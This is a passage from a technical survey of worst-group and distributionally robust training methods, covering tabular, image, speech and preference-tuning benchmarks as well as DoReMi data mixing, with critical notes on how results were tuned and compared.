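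On every dataset, tree ensembles matched or beat all the other models in overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap in accuracy between groups. Two other models had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on one dataset each, but within the margin of error. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, was significantly better than chi-squared DRO and group DRO, both overall and on the worst group. It also trained much faster. On census records of about 500,000 people, roughly 12,000 training runs of XGBoost took one day of processor time, or about 7 seconds each. Chi-squared DRO took 58 days on a graphics processor for 3,250 runs, or about 26 minutes each.

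The worst-group objective may still be useful despite these results. Gardner and colleagues tested the DRO methods with neural networks because these methods need a model whose loss changes smoothly with its parameters. Neural networks often do worse than trees on tabular data, and the comparison didn't include trees trained for the worst-off group. It also used broad groups, dividing each dataset into four by two yes-or-no attributes, such as race and sex.

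Picking the configuration with the highest overall accuracy usually gave good worst-group accuracy too. The median correlation between the two measures was 0.87. Picking the configuration with the lowest CVaR instead significantly lowered worst-group accuracy for chi-squared DRO and group DRO, but made little difference for trees.

### Forty census tasks and two small datasets

Barrainkua and colleagues got a more favourable result for robust training when they tested their own method, SPECTRE, against ten others. They ran two tasks, predicting employment and income from census data, in each of 20 US states and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. SPECTRE had the highest average worst-group accuracy and varied least between states, even compared with three methods that used group labels in training. Its largest gains for the worst-off groups over XGBoost, the most accurate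 model overall, were 20% to 40%, though typical gains were smaller. Overall accuracy fell by at most 1% to 4%.

The groups may explain part of the difference from Gardner and colleagues' results. The census tasks used detailed racial categories, some of them tiny. In Vermont, 96% of people were white and several categories each made up less than 0.2%, so a worst-group score could depend on a handful of people.

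The next table gives accuracy in per cent on the two smaller datasets. In German Credit, "status" combines sex and marital status.

| Method | Compas: overall | Compas: worst race | German Credit: overall | German Credit: worst status group | German Credit: worst status-and-age group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 66.9 | 59.5 | 72.7 | 54.7 | 12.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.1 | 56.6 | 73.5 | 55.1 | 20.0 |
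| Hashimoto and colleagues' DRO | 51.7 | 36.6 | 54.9 | 46.5 | 29.6 |
| Adversarially reweighted learning | 68.1 | 55.3 | 74.0 | 60.9 | 20.0 |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | 58.6 | 55.1 | 47.1 | 41.4 | 34.5 |
| SPECTRE, tuned for accuracy | 67.9 | 56.0 | 71.1 | 62.9 | 44.1 |
| SPECTRE, tuned for accuracy and worst-class error | 67.6 | 59.0 | 70.4 | 61.6 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO, with labels | 67.1 | 56.6 | 74.1 | 54.5 | 18.9 |

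On Compas, the older label-free method of Hashimoto and colleagues was right for only 36.6% of people in the worst-off race, and no method beat plain logistic regression on this measure. Barrainkua and colleagues write that SPECTRE had the best overall accuracy and the second-best worst-race accuracy among label-free methods, but the two results come from different tuning rules. Under the rule that gave the best overall accuracy, 68.2%, accuracy for the worst-off race was 53.9%.

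SPECTRE did better on German Credit. It beat logistic regression by 7 to 8 points for the worst status group, and by about 30 points when the groups were also split by age. But its overall accuracy was barely higher than a lender would get by approving everyone, since 70% of the people in the dataset have good credit.

Group DRO may have been at a disadvantage in these tests because Barrainkua and colleagues generally trained neural networks for 1,000 passes through the data. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs early stopping or a strong penalty.

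### Simple balancing on images and text

For images and text, the early successes of group DRO led researchers to look for methods that needed fewer labels. *Just Train Twice* proposed a method of the same name, JTT, which works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes, so that it can't memorise the data.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on data in which each listed example appears several times, for instance 50 times.

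An ordinary model that relies on the background will misclassify most waterbirds on land, so JTT's list of misclassified photographs includes most of them without using group labels. On the Waterbirds dataset, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Replacing each listed photograph with a random one from the same group barely changed the result, so JTT seems to work mainly by changing how common each group is.

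In the JTT paper's own tests, the method closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between average-loss training and group DRO. CVaR training gained much less. Its list of highest-loss examples changes at every step, and on Waterbirds, waterbirds on land varied between 1% and 10% of that list. Updating JTT's list every ten passes instead of keeping it fixed lowered its worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 77.1%.

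In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried an even simpler approach. They made all groups equally common, either by discarding examples from the larger groups or by drawing examples from the smaller groups more often. They also tried balancing the classes (the correct answers), which requires no group labels. They tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings per dataset and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

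| Training | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average-loss | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Classes drawn equally often | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Groups drawn equally often | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Larger groups cut to size | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
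| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averaged 81.3%, against 82.2% for simply cutting every group to the size of the smallest. This simpler method keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds photographs, and each pass through the data took about an eighth as long as with group DRO. It was also the only method whose accuracy barely fell, by 1.5 points on average, when the researchers ruled out early stopping and strong penalties.

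Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give a theoretical reason to expect similar results from group DRO and training with fixed group weights. They prove that at any solution of the group DRO problem, the training loss under some fixed weighting of the groups has zero slope, even for neural networks. The slope is also zero at a maximum, so training with those weights might not find the solution, but they consider this unlikely in large networks.

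However, the theorem doesn't provide the weights, and equal weights seem to be wrong for MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain words such as "never". Fully balancing the groups by cutting each one to the size of the smallest removes a minor shortcut but discards more than 95% of the data. Group DRO can instead raise a rare group's weight only as far as that group's losses require.

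On CelebA, average-loss training reached 79.7%, far above the 47.2% that *Just Train Twice* had reported for the same kind of training. A large part of group DRO's advantage in earlier CelebA tests may therefore have come from comparing it with a model whose settings were poor for the worst group.

### Broader benchmarks

Waterbirds and CelebA both have spurious correlations, so methods that do well on them may not help when a group does badly for other reasons. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. In their main comparison, no method had group labels for training or tuning, and methods that normally use groups used classes instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are collections of chest X-rays, and Living17 contains photographs of animals.

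| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Living17 | Mean of all 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average-loss | 69.1 | 57.6 | 41.7 | 68.6 | 27.7 | 59.9 |
| Group DRO, by class | 73.1 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 31.1 | 64.5 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 60.2 | 50.2 | 68.0 | 27.3 | 57.8 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 60.4 | 64.9 | 28.3 | 60.1 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced classes | 89.0 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 26.3 | 66.2 |

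The methods helped when the data had spurious correlations or when one class was much rarer than the other. CheXpert alone accounts for 60% of group DRO's average gain. The methods did little when some groups were rare regardless of the correct answer. MIMIC-CXR mainly has this kind of imbalance, and the best method improved on average-loss training there by 0.1 points. This is discouraging for fairness, because many demographic minorities are in this position. The methods also did little when the test data contained groups that were missing from the training data, as in Living17.

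The most successful approach, in the last row of the table, trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains only its last layer on balanced data. When Yang and colleagues balanced the data for this layer alone, worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with a rare class, but it did not rise on datasets where some groups were rare. On those, balancing the data for the earlier layers raised it by 1.1 points. Using larger and more varied datasets for the network's initial training also consistently helped the worst group. As with trees on tabular data, models that performed better overall often performed better for the worst group too.

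A model with high worst-group accuracy can also have low precision, which is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Among the models that Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. A hospital that chose its X-ray model by worst-group accuracy alone might therefore get more false alarms.

Later tests confirm that rankings depend on the benchmark. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) redrew photographs in different visual styles to create a collection with 4,800 groups. Simple balancing remained competitive, but the ranking of the methods changed as the number of groups grew. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 44.0% on Living17, compared with 53.3% for average-loss training, when both methods trained a classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained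 image model. Jo and colleagues found that a method that slightly outperformed theirs on the ordinary CelebA lost about 35% of its worst-group accuracy when the blond men in the test data differed from those in training.

### A group the model cannot learn

Słowik and Bottou explain one kind of failure with a simple argument. Suppose we train a model for group k alone and reach the lowest loss that this type of model can achieve for the group:

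r*ₖ = min over θ: Lₖ(θ)

A model that serves several groups is limited to the same possible parameters as a model trained only for group k, so its loss on group k can't be lower than r*ₖ. If r*ₖ is too high, no reweighting will lower the loss enough, and the developer needs better features, better data or a different type of model.

Barrainkua and colleagues use this argument to explain why SPECTRE didn't help on Compas, where most of the models they trained on a single race also did poorly. The explanation is plausible, but the test is weak for the smallest groups, because a model trained on a dozen people will do badly even if a good rule exists. Data from other groups might help it find that rule. Słowik and Bottou recommend including the other groups with a lower weight when estimating r*ₖ for a small group.

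Trying to help a group with a high r*ₖ can also do a lot of harm to everyone else. In the running example, suppose the minority's true values vary around 1 with a variance of 2, perhaps because a faulty instrument measured them. Their group loss is then (1 − θ)² + 2, which is never below 2.

| Aim of training | θ | Majority loss | Minority loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest average loss | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.81 |
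| Lowest worst-group loss | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest worst-group excess over r*ₖ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Worst-group training ignores the majority completely, because the minority has the higher loss at every θ up to 1. Compared with θ = 0.5, it lowers the minority's loss by 11% and quadruples the majority's. The last row uses a remedy that Słowik and Bottou propose, which is to subtract a constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

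minimise over θ: maxₖ { Lₖ(θ) − rₖ }

Setting rₖ = r*ₖ compares each group's loss with the lowest loss the model could achieve for that group. This is fairer to the majority, but it treats the minority's higher minimum loss as given. If that loss is high because past developers collected poor data on the minority, accepting it is hard to defend. Słowik and Bottou therefore advise developers to use DRO only after checking that the values of r*ₖ are acceptable.

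### When worst-case training prefers a coin toss

The method of Hashimoto and colleagues classified only 51.7% of people in Compas correctly, which is hardly better than guessing. One likely reason is that training uses a substitute for the zero-one loss. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that the steepness of this substitute makes robust methods sensitive to outliers. A common substitute is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct answer. The log loss is 4.6 for a confident error with p = 0.01 and 0.71 for a narrow one with p = 0.49, although the test counts each as one error.

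Combined with CVaR, this loss can favor a useless model. For a yes-or-no decision, every error has p below 0.5 and so a loss above ln 2 (about 0.69). If a model is wrong for at least a fraction α of people, its worst-served fraction α consists entirely of errors, so its CVaR is above ln 2. A model that gives everyone a probability of 50% has a loss of exactly ln 2 for each person, so its CVaR is lower. With α = 0.1, a model that gives everyone 50% therefore scores better under CVaR than one that is right for 90% of people. The same is true of the matching chi-squared ball, because its worst-case loss is never below the CVaR.

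The best models on Compas misclassified about a third of the people in the test data. Unless a network memorises its training data, any α below a third could push it towards this solution. That would also explain why Gardner and colleagues found models with a low CVaR and very low accuracy.

### The lowest of several noisy scores

Other differences between methods may be partly noise. With logistic regression on Compas, accuracy averaged 59.5% for the worst-off race, and the largest gap between races averaged 33.9 points, so accuracy for the best-served race averaged about 93%. Overall accuracy was 67%. Such extreme scores probably come from very small groups. Only about a dozen of the 6,167 people in the data are Native American, so a test set with 30% of the data would include three or four of them.

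A lead of a few points in these tests is very weak evidence that one method is better, because results varied widely across the ten random divisions of the data. Worst-race accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points for logistic regression and 20 for adversarially reweighted learning. On German Credit with age included, logistic regression had a standard deviation of 15.8 points, higher than its mean of 12.5.

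Small groups also bias the worst-group score downwards. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of four groups, and the test data include ten people from each. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 55%. The bias grows with the number of groups. Mussard and colleagues recommend tuning on the several worst groups together instead of only the worst one, and found that this improved final worst-group accuracy when there were many groups.

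### How tuning brings group labels back

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose which trained model to keep. After each pass through the training data, the researcher measures accuracy on held-out examples, called validation data. If these examples have group labels, the researcher can keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy across all passes and settings. In the tests by Idrissi and colleagues, 50 combinations of settings and 360 passes gave 18,000 versions of each type of model on Waterbirds. Choosing among them by worst-group accuracy makes even the result of average-loss training depend on group labels.

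Early stopping is part of the same choice. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists group DRO as using group labels for training, tuning and early stopping. JTT uses group labels to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples that model got wrong. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model was trained for 40 to 60 passes over the data, and worse outside that range.

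The next table shows where the main published results used group labels. *ProME* (2026) and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) present two of the newer methods.

| Method | Training | Tuning | Evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balancing groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| JTT | No | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR, as tested in *Just Train Twice* | No | Yes | Yes |
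| CVaR or chi-squared DRO with trimming | No | Yes | Yes |
| *ProME* | Only for the final classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarially reweighted learning | No | No | Yes |
| SPECTRE | No | No | Yes |
| Tree ensembles, chosen by overall accuracy | No | No | Yes |
| *Evidential Alignment* | No | No | Yes |

Published comparisons can hide this difference. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but a developer without group labels couldn't reproduce the results.

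Idrissi and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy falls when developers tune on average accuracy instead. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Training | Group labels in training | Tuned with group labels | Tuned on average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average-loss | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Classes drawn equally often | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
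| Groups drawn equally often | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Larger groups cut to size | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Average-loss training with group labels for tuning scored 73.5%, while group DRO with labels only for training scored 65.6%. Without labels for tuning, JTT did worse than average-loss training. *Just Train Twice* reports an even larger drop on CelebA, where JTT's worst-group accuracy was 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy.

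### Tuning with few labels or none

Yang and colleagues found that tuning without group labels works much better when you pick the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, rather than the highest overall accuracy. Across six datasets, picking by worst-class accuracy gave worst-group accuracy only 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when picking by overall accuracy. On CheXpert, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

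The rule works when the worst-off group belongs to a class that the model often misses, such as blond men in CelebA. It can fail when a model makes errors on a minority in both classes. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of each class. A model that is right for 90% of the majority and 50% of the minority has an accuracy of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% in each class. A model that is right for 86% of each group has the same accuracy, although it is far better for the minority.

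Another option is to infer the groups with the model and tune on the worst of those, as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) does. In its tests on one dataset of handwritten digits, the score for the inferred groups had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with true worst-group accuracy during training. The method still reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy there, but average-loss training reached 93.9%. *Evidential Alignment*, which also tunes without group labels, reports results competitive with retraining the last layer on group-balanced data.

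A small labelled sample may be the more practical choice. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses group labels for 3% to 15% of the validation data, depending on the dataset. One part is used to train a model that predicts the groups, and the other is used for tuning. JTT did as well on Waterbirds with 119 labelled photographs as with ten times as many. With half of those 119, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.9% to 76.0%, probably because only six or seven of those photographs showed waterbirds on land.

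## Does worst-group training work for speech recognition and language models?

Worst-group training compares groups by their losses, so it works only if a given loss means roughly the same quality of service in every group. This is often not true for speech recognisers and language models. They produce long sequences of characters or words, and their losses depend on the length of the recordings and the predictability of the text as well as on the quality of the model. A language with long recordings can have the highest loss even if the model transcribes it well.

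### A high loss without bad service

Suppose a developer trains one recogniser on equal amounts of data from two languages. Language A has long recordings, so its loss can't fall below 3, while language B's can fall to 1. A single setting θ, between 0 and 1, trades one language off against the other:

L_A(θ) = 3 + θ² and L_B(θ) = 1 + (1 − θ)²

Language A has a higher loss than language B at every θ, so worst-group training minimizes only language A's loss, which gives θ = 0. Group DRO does this by shifting weight from B to A. The gap in loss is 1 + 2θ, which is at least 1, so with a step size of 0.01, A's weight relative to B's grows by at least 1% per step. After 500 steps, A has more than 99% of the weight.

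Słowik and Bottou's remedy is to subtract each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss and minimise the largest difference, which gives θ = 0.5 here. Finding those lowest losses may require training a separate model for each group. It takes less computation to train one reference model on all the data and use its loss on each group as that group's baseline.

This shortcut can lead back to the reference model itself. The reference model's excess over itself is zero for every group, so another model achieves a lower worst excess only if it has a lower loss than the reference on every group. Suppose that 90% of the reference model's training data came from language A. Average-loss training then gives θ = 0.1, with losses of 3.01 and 1.81. No other θ improves on both, so minimising the worst excess gives θ = 0.1 again.

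| Aim of training | θ | A's loss above its minimum | B's loss above its minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest average loss, equal data | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest worst excess over the true minimums | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lowest worst excess over the 90% reference | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If the reference model neglected a group, an excess-loss objective can preserve that neglect.

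### Recognising many languages

Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, studied recognisers that handle several languages and use a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The model cuts a recording into short slices and, for each slice, gives a probability to every character and to a blank. Merging repeated characters and then dropping the blanks turns the slices into text, so "c-aa-t" and "cc-a-t" both become "cat". The loss is

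−log Σ P(sequence), summing over all sequences that give the correct text

Each sequence's probability is the product of its symbol probabilities across the slices, so it usually shrinks as the recording gets longer. If only one sequence gave the correct text, a recording of 500 slices with a probability of 99% for each correct symbol would have a loss of 5.0. A recording of 100 slices at 98% would have a loss of 2.0, despite the lower accuracy. In the researchers' data, Spanish had many long recordings, and group DRO gave it extra weight although it was among the best-recognised languages.

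Dividing the loss by the length of the recording or the text did not fix this, because languages also differ in their sounds and recording quality. Bartelds and colleagues decided against subtracting baselines because they knew of no reliable and practical way to estimate each language's difficulty. Their method, CTC-DRO, changes group DRO in two other ways.

Each batch contains about 50 seconds of audio in one language, and the algorithm adds up the losses in the batch instead of averaging them, so it compares losses over roughly equal amounts of audio. In one of the datasets, recordings last 2.6 seconds on average in Min Nan, a Chinese language, and 12.6 seconds in Romanian, so a batch holds about nineteen Min Nan recordings or four Romanian ones.

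The other change slows the growth of weights that are already large. Group DRO multiplies a group's weight qₖ by exp(ηLₖ), while CTC-DRO multiplies it by

exp(η Lₖ / (qₖ + α))

where α is a smoothing constant, unrelated to the α in CVaR. The weights stop changing when Lₖ/(qₖ + α) is the same for every group. In the example with languages A and B, α = 0.1 gives θ ≈ 0.29 and leaves B's loss 0.50 above its minimum, compared with 1 under group DRO. A larger α makes the method more like group DRO, and α = 1 gives θ ≈ 0.12. Smoothing therefore reduces the harm from incomparable losses but doesn't remove it.

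The researchers tested the method on two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, with five sets of six languages. They chose each set to include two languages on which earlier models had performed very badly and two on which they had performed very well. Each language had one hour of training audio, and two of the sets also had a version with more data for most languages. The baseline was average-loss training with the same 50-second batches. The table gives the character error rate, in per cent, for the worst-served language. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra characters, so it can exceed 100%.

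| Languages | MMS: average-loss | MMS: group DRO | MMS: CTC-DRO | XLS-R: average-loss | XLS-R: group DRO | XLS-R: CTC-DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech, Mandarin, Min Nan, Polish, Romanian, Spanish | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 57.6 |
| The same, with more data | 67.5 | 96.3 | 62.8 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 67.5 |
| Cantonese, Croatian, English, Italian, Persian, Slovak | 49.4 | 55.5 | 44.4 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
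| The same, with more data | 66.9 | 105.4 | 48.1 | 97.2 | 102.9 | 51.4 |
| Khmer, Korean, Northern Kurdish, Nynorsk, Southern Ndebele, Tatar | 34.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| Sindhi, Slovenian, Southern Sotho, Spanish, Urdu, Western Mari | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 24.2 |
| English, German, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian, Spanish | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 |

Ordinary group DRO made results worse for the worst-served language in 7 of the 14 comparisons and raised the average error in all of them. CTC-DRO improved results for the worst-served language every time. It also lowered the average error in 13 comparisons, so results for the other languages did not, on the whole, get worse in exchange. In the remaining comparison, the average rose from 17.0% to 17.7%.

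The way the researchers chose the final models probably exaggerates the gain over the baseline. They kept the version of each DRO model that most improved the worst-served language on held-out data, but kept the baseline version with the lowest held-out loss. The comparison between the two DRO methods is fairer, and the matched batches and the smoothing both seem to matter. On the last set with MMS, the worst-served language's error rose from 57.5% to 84.6% without the matched batches and to 102.1% without the smoothing.

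Even the improved recogniser got more than half of the Japanese characters wrong. Bartelds and colleagues write that recognition has to improve further before developers can deploy it for many languages.

### Recognising different accents

Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, applied group DRO to speakers of one language, English. They fine-tuned two families of pretrained recognisers, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, on 40 hours of conversation, with speakers divided into 26 groups by accent. They also tried an objective that added the average loss, the worst-group loss and two terms meant to discourage overconfidence and reliance on misleading patterns. The table gives the mean word error rate across accents and the gap between the best and worst accents, both in percentage points, for four of the seven models.

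| Model | Average-loss: mean | Average-loss: gap | Group DRO: mean | Group DRO: gap | Combined: mean | Combined: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large | 26.7 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 24.1 | 30.8 |
| Whisper medium | 31.8 | 47.6 | 38.2 | 48.3 | 28.2 | 35.3 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 29.4 | 43.3 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 27.1 | 37.6 |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 40.5 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 38.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

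Group DRO raised the mean error on all five sizes of Whisper and widened the gap on four of them, but it lowered both on the two SeamlessM4T models. The combined objective had the lowest mean error on every size of Whisper, but on four of the five it left a wider gap than average-loss training did. Swain and colleagues don't test whether losses were comparable across accents, so it is unclear why the results differed. An earlier study, *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024), found that group DRO made accuracy more even across accents without lowering the mean, but its model only had to identify the accent.

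The worst-off group can also depend on the model. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found that speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error of any age group with Whisper models and the lowest with Qwen3 models, so group weights learned for one recogniser may not suit another. The choice of groups matters too. One version of Whisper had an error rate of 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. The paper attributes this gap to ethnicity, because Black and Native American speakers made up a disproportionate share of the native English speakers. Grouping speakers by first language would give native English speakers the most weight without singling out the ones the model served badly.

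### Tuning a language model for its least satisfied users

Developers usually tune a language model with people's judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and a second model learns to assign each answer a reward r that predicts their choices:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The developer then tunes the language model to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A single reward model shared by all users mostly reflects the majority's preferences.

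Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model for each group. At every step, their algorithm finds the group with the lowest mean reward and changes the language model to raise it. For example, suppose that 80% of users want cheerful film reviews and 20% want short ones:

| Answer | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average over users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
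| Long and cheerful | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Short and neutral | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Short and cheerful | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Tuning for the average leads to the long, cheerful review, while max-min tuning leads to the short, cheerful one. With the switch to max-min tuning, the majority loses 0.3 and the minority gains 0.7.

Rewards are also hard to compare across groups here. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes none of the predicted choices, but max-min tuning would then treat the other group as worse off. A developer could avoid this by measuring each group's gain over the untuned model, which is again an excess over a reference.

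The method doesn't need group labels, but it does need a record of which choices came from the same person. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats. The developer chooses the number of groups. The method would fail without several choices per person. If 60% of people prefer one answer, the population may be two groups with opposite tastes or one group that is nearly indifferent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that comparisons alone may not separate such cases.

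Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews like those in the example. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences of the 80%, and review length supplied those of the 20%. The language model wrote positive but wordy reviews with a single reward model, and positive and concise ones with max-min tuning.

A larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated users from three pairs of groups. The table shows the percentage of the time that GPT-4 judged the tuned model's answers better than the original model's.

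| Groups | Single reward, equal numbers | Single reward, ten A users per B user | Max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1: A | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.5 |
| Pair 1: B | 52.0 | 45.1 | 60.0 |
| Pair 2: A | 53.7 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Pair 2: B | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Pair 3: A | 55.9 | 56.0 | 57.8 |
| Pair 3: B | 52.6 | 45.0 | 55.6 |

Compared with the single reward model in the third column, max-min tuning raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. However, the max-min models appear to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, which would make the second column the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, the less satisfied group gained about 8 points in the first pair, 1 in the second and 3 in the third. With 50 test questions, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these gains could be due to chance.

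Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without a reward model. They build on direct preference optimisation, which measures how much tuning has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, subtracts the same figure for the rejected answer, and penalises the model when the difference h is small:

loss = −log σ(βh), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β is a constant

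Their method computes this loss for each group and minimises the highest, with group weights that grow as in group DRO. They abbreviate it to GRPO, which usually stands for an unrelated method, Group-Relative Policy Optimization. The prompt includes the user's group, so the model can answer different groups differently, which requires less compromise between groups than MaxMin-RLHF.

Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change this loss, but disagreement within a group raises it. If 60% of a group prefer one answer, a model that predicts exactly 60% still has a mean loss of 0.67. If 90% of another group prefer one answer and the model predicts 70%, its loss is only 0.44. Worst-group training would therefore give more weight to the first group, even though the model predicts that group's preference rate exactly.

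The test used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and a variant of the method with squared loss. Compared with the same tuning without group weights, this variant lowered the highest loss of any country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap in loss between countries. The survey respondents were real people, but they never compared the model's answers. For each question, the researchers treated a country's most popular answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. This removed disagreement within countries from the data and trained the model against the views of anyone who had chosen a less popular answer. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that it may lower average performance.

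Later work has mostly changed other parts of the process. *MPO* (2025) points to practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF and instead combines different preferences after training. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies explicit priorities between groups when deciding whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses real raters with known demographics, but aims to represent the population rather than help its least satisfied group. It notes that public preference data rarely include such detailed demographics, which may explain why tests of worst-group tuning have relied on substitutes.

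There is still a case for paying attention to the worst-off group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tuned four models towards the opinions of 13 real demographic groups, and found that some groups gained more than others from the same training budget. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that ordinary preference tuning did not systematically make models represent countries more equally. Neither paper tested worst-group training as a remedy. Favouring the least satisfied group also needs its own justification, because how to combine people's preferences is a social and policy question, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues.

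### Choosing the mixture of training text

Before this tuning, a language model learns to predict text from many sources, such as web pages, books and computer code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to decide how much of each source to include:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, where each source is a group and its loss is the excess over the reference model's loss.
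3. Average the group weights over the whole of this training run.
4. Discard both small models and train a large one in the ordinary way, drawing text in proportion to the averaged weights.

The excess loss matters because some text is inherently hard to predict. The large model did worse when the researchers used only the second model's loss, which favours the hardest sources.

When applied to the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of one collection of medical papers from 11% to 0.5%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture predicted text from all 22 sources better than one trained on the original mixture. Its accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks was 6.5 points higher, and it matched the original model's accuracy after 2.6 times fewer steps. The DoReMi paper suggests that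 very easy and very hard sources need few examples, which leaves room for text that helps with everything else.

Later tests were less favourable. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared DoReMi with using equal amounts of each source. The models had 160 million parameters and were trained on six collections. They were scored by average perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DoReMi did better on three collections and worse on three. In the worst case, it raised perplexity from 41.6 to 48.5. The paper shows that DoReMi's weight updates assume that training on one source doesn't affect how well the model predicts the others, which is often wrong.

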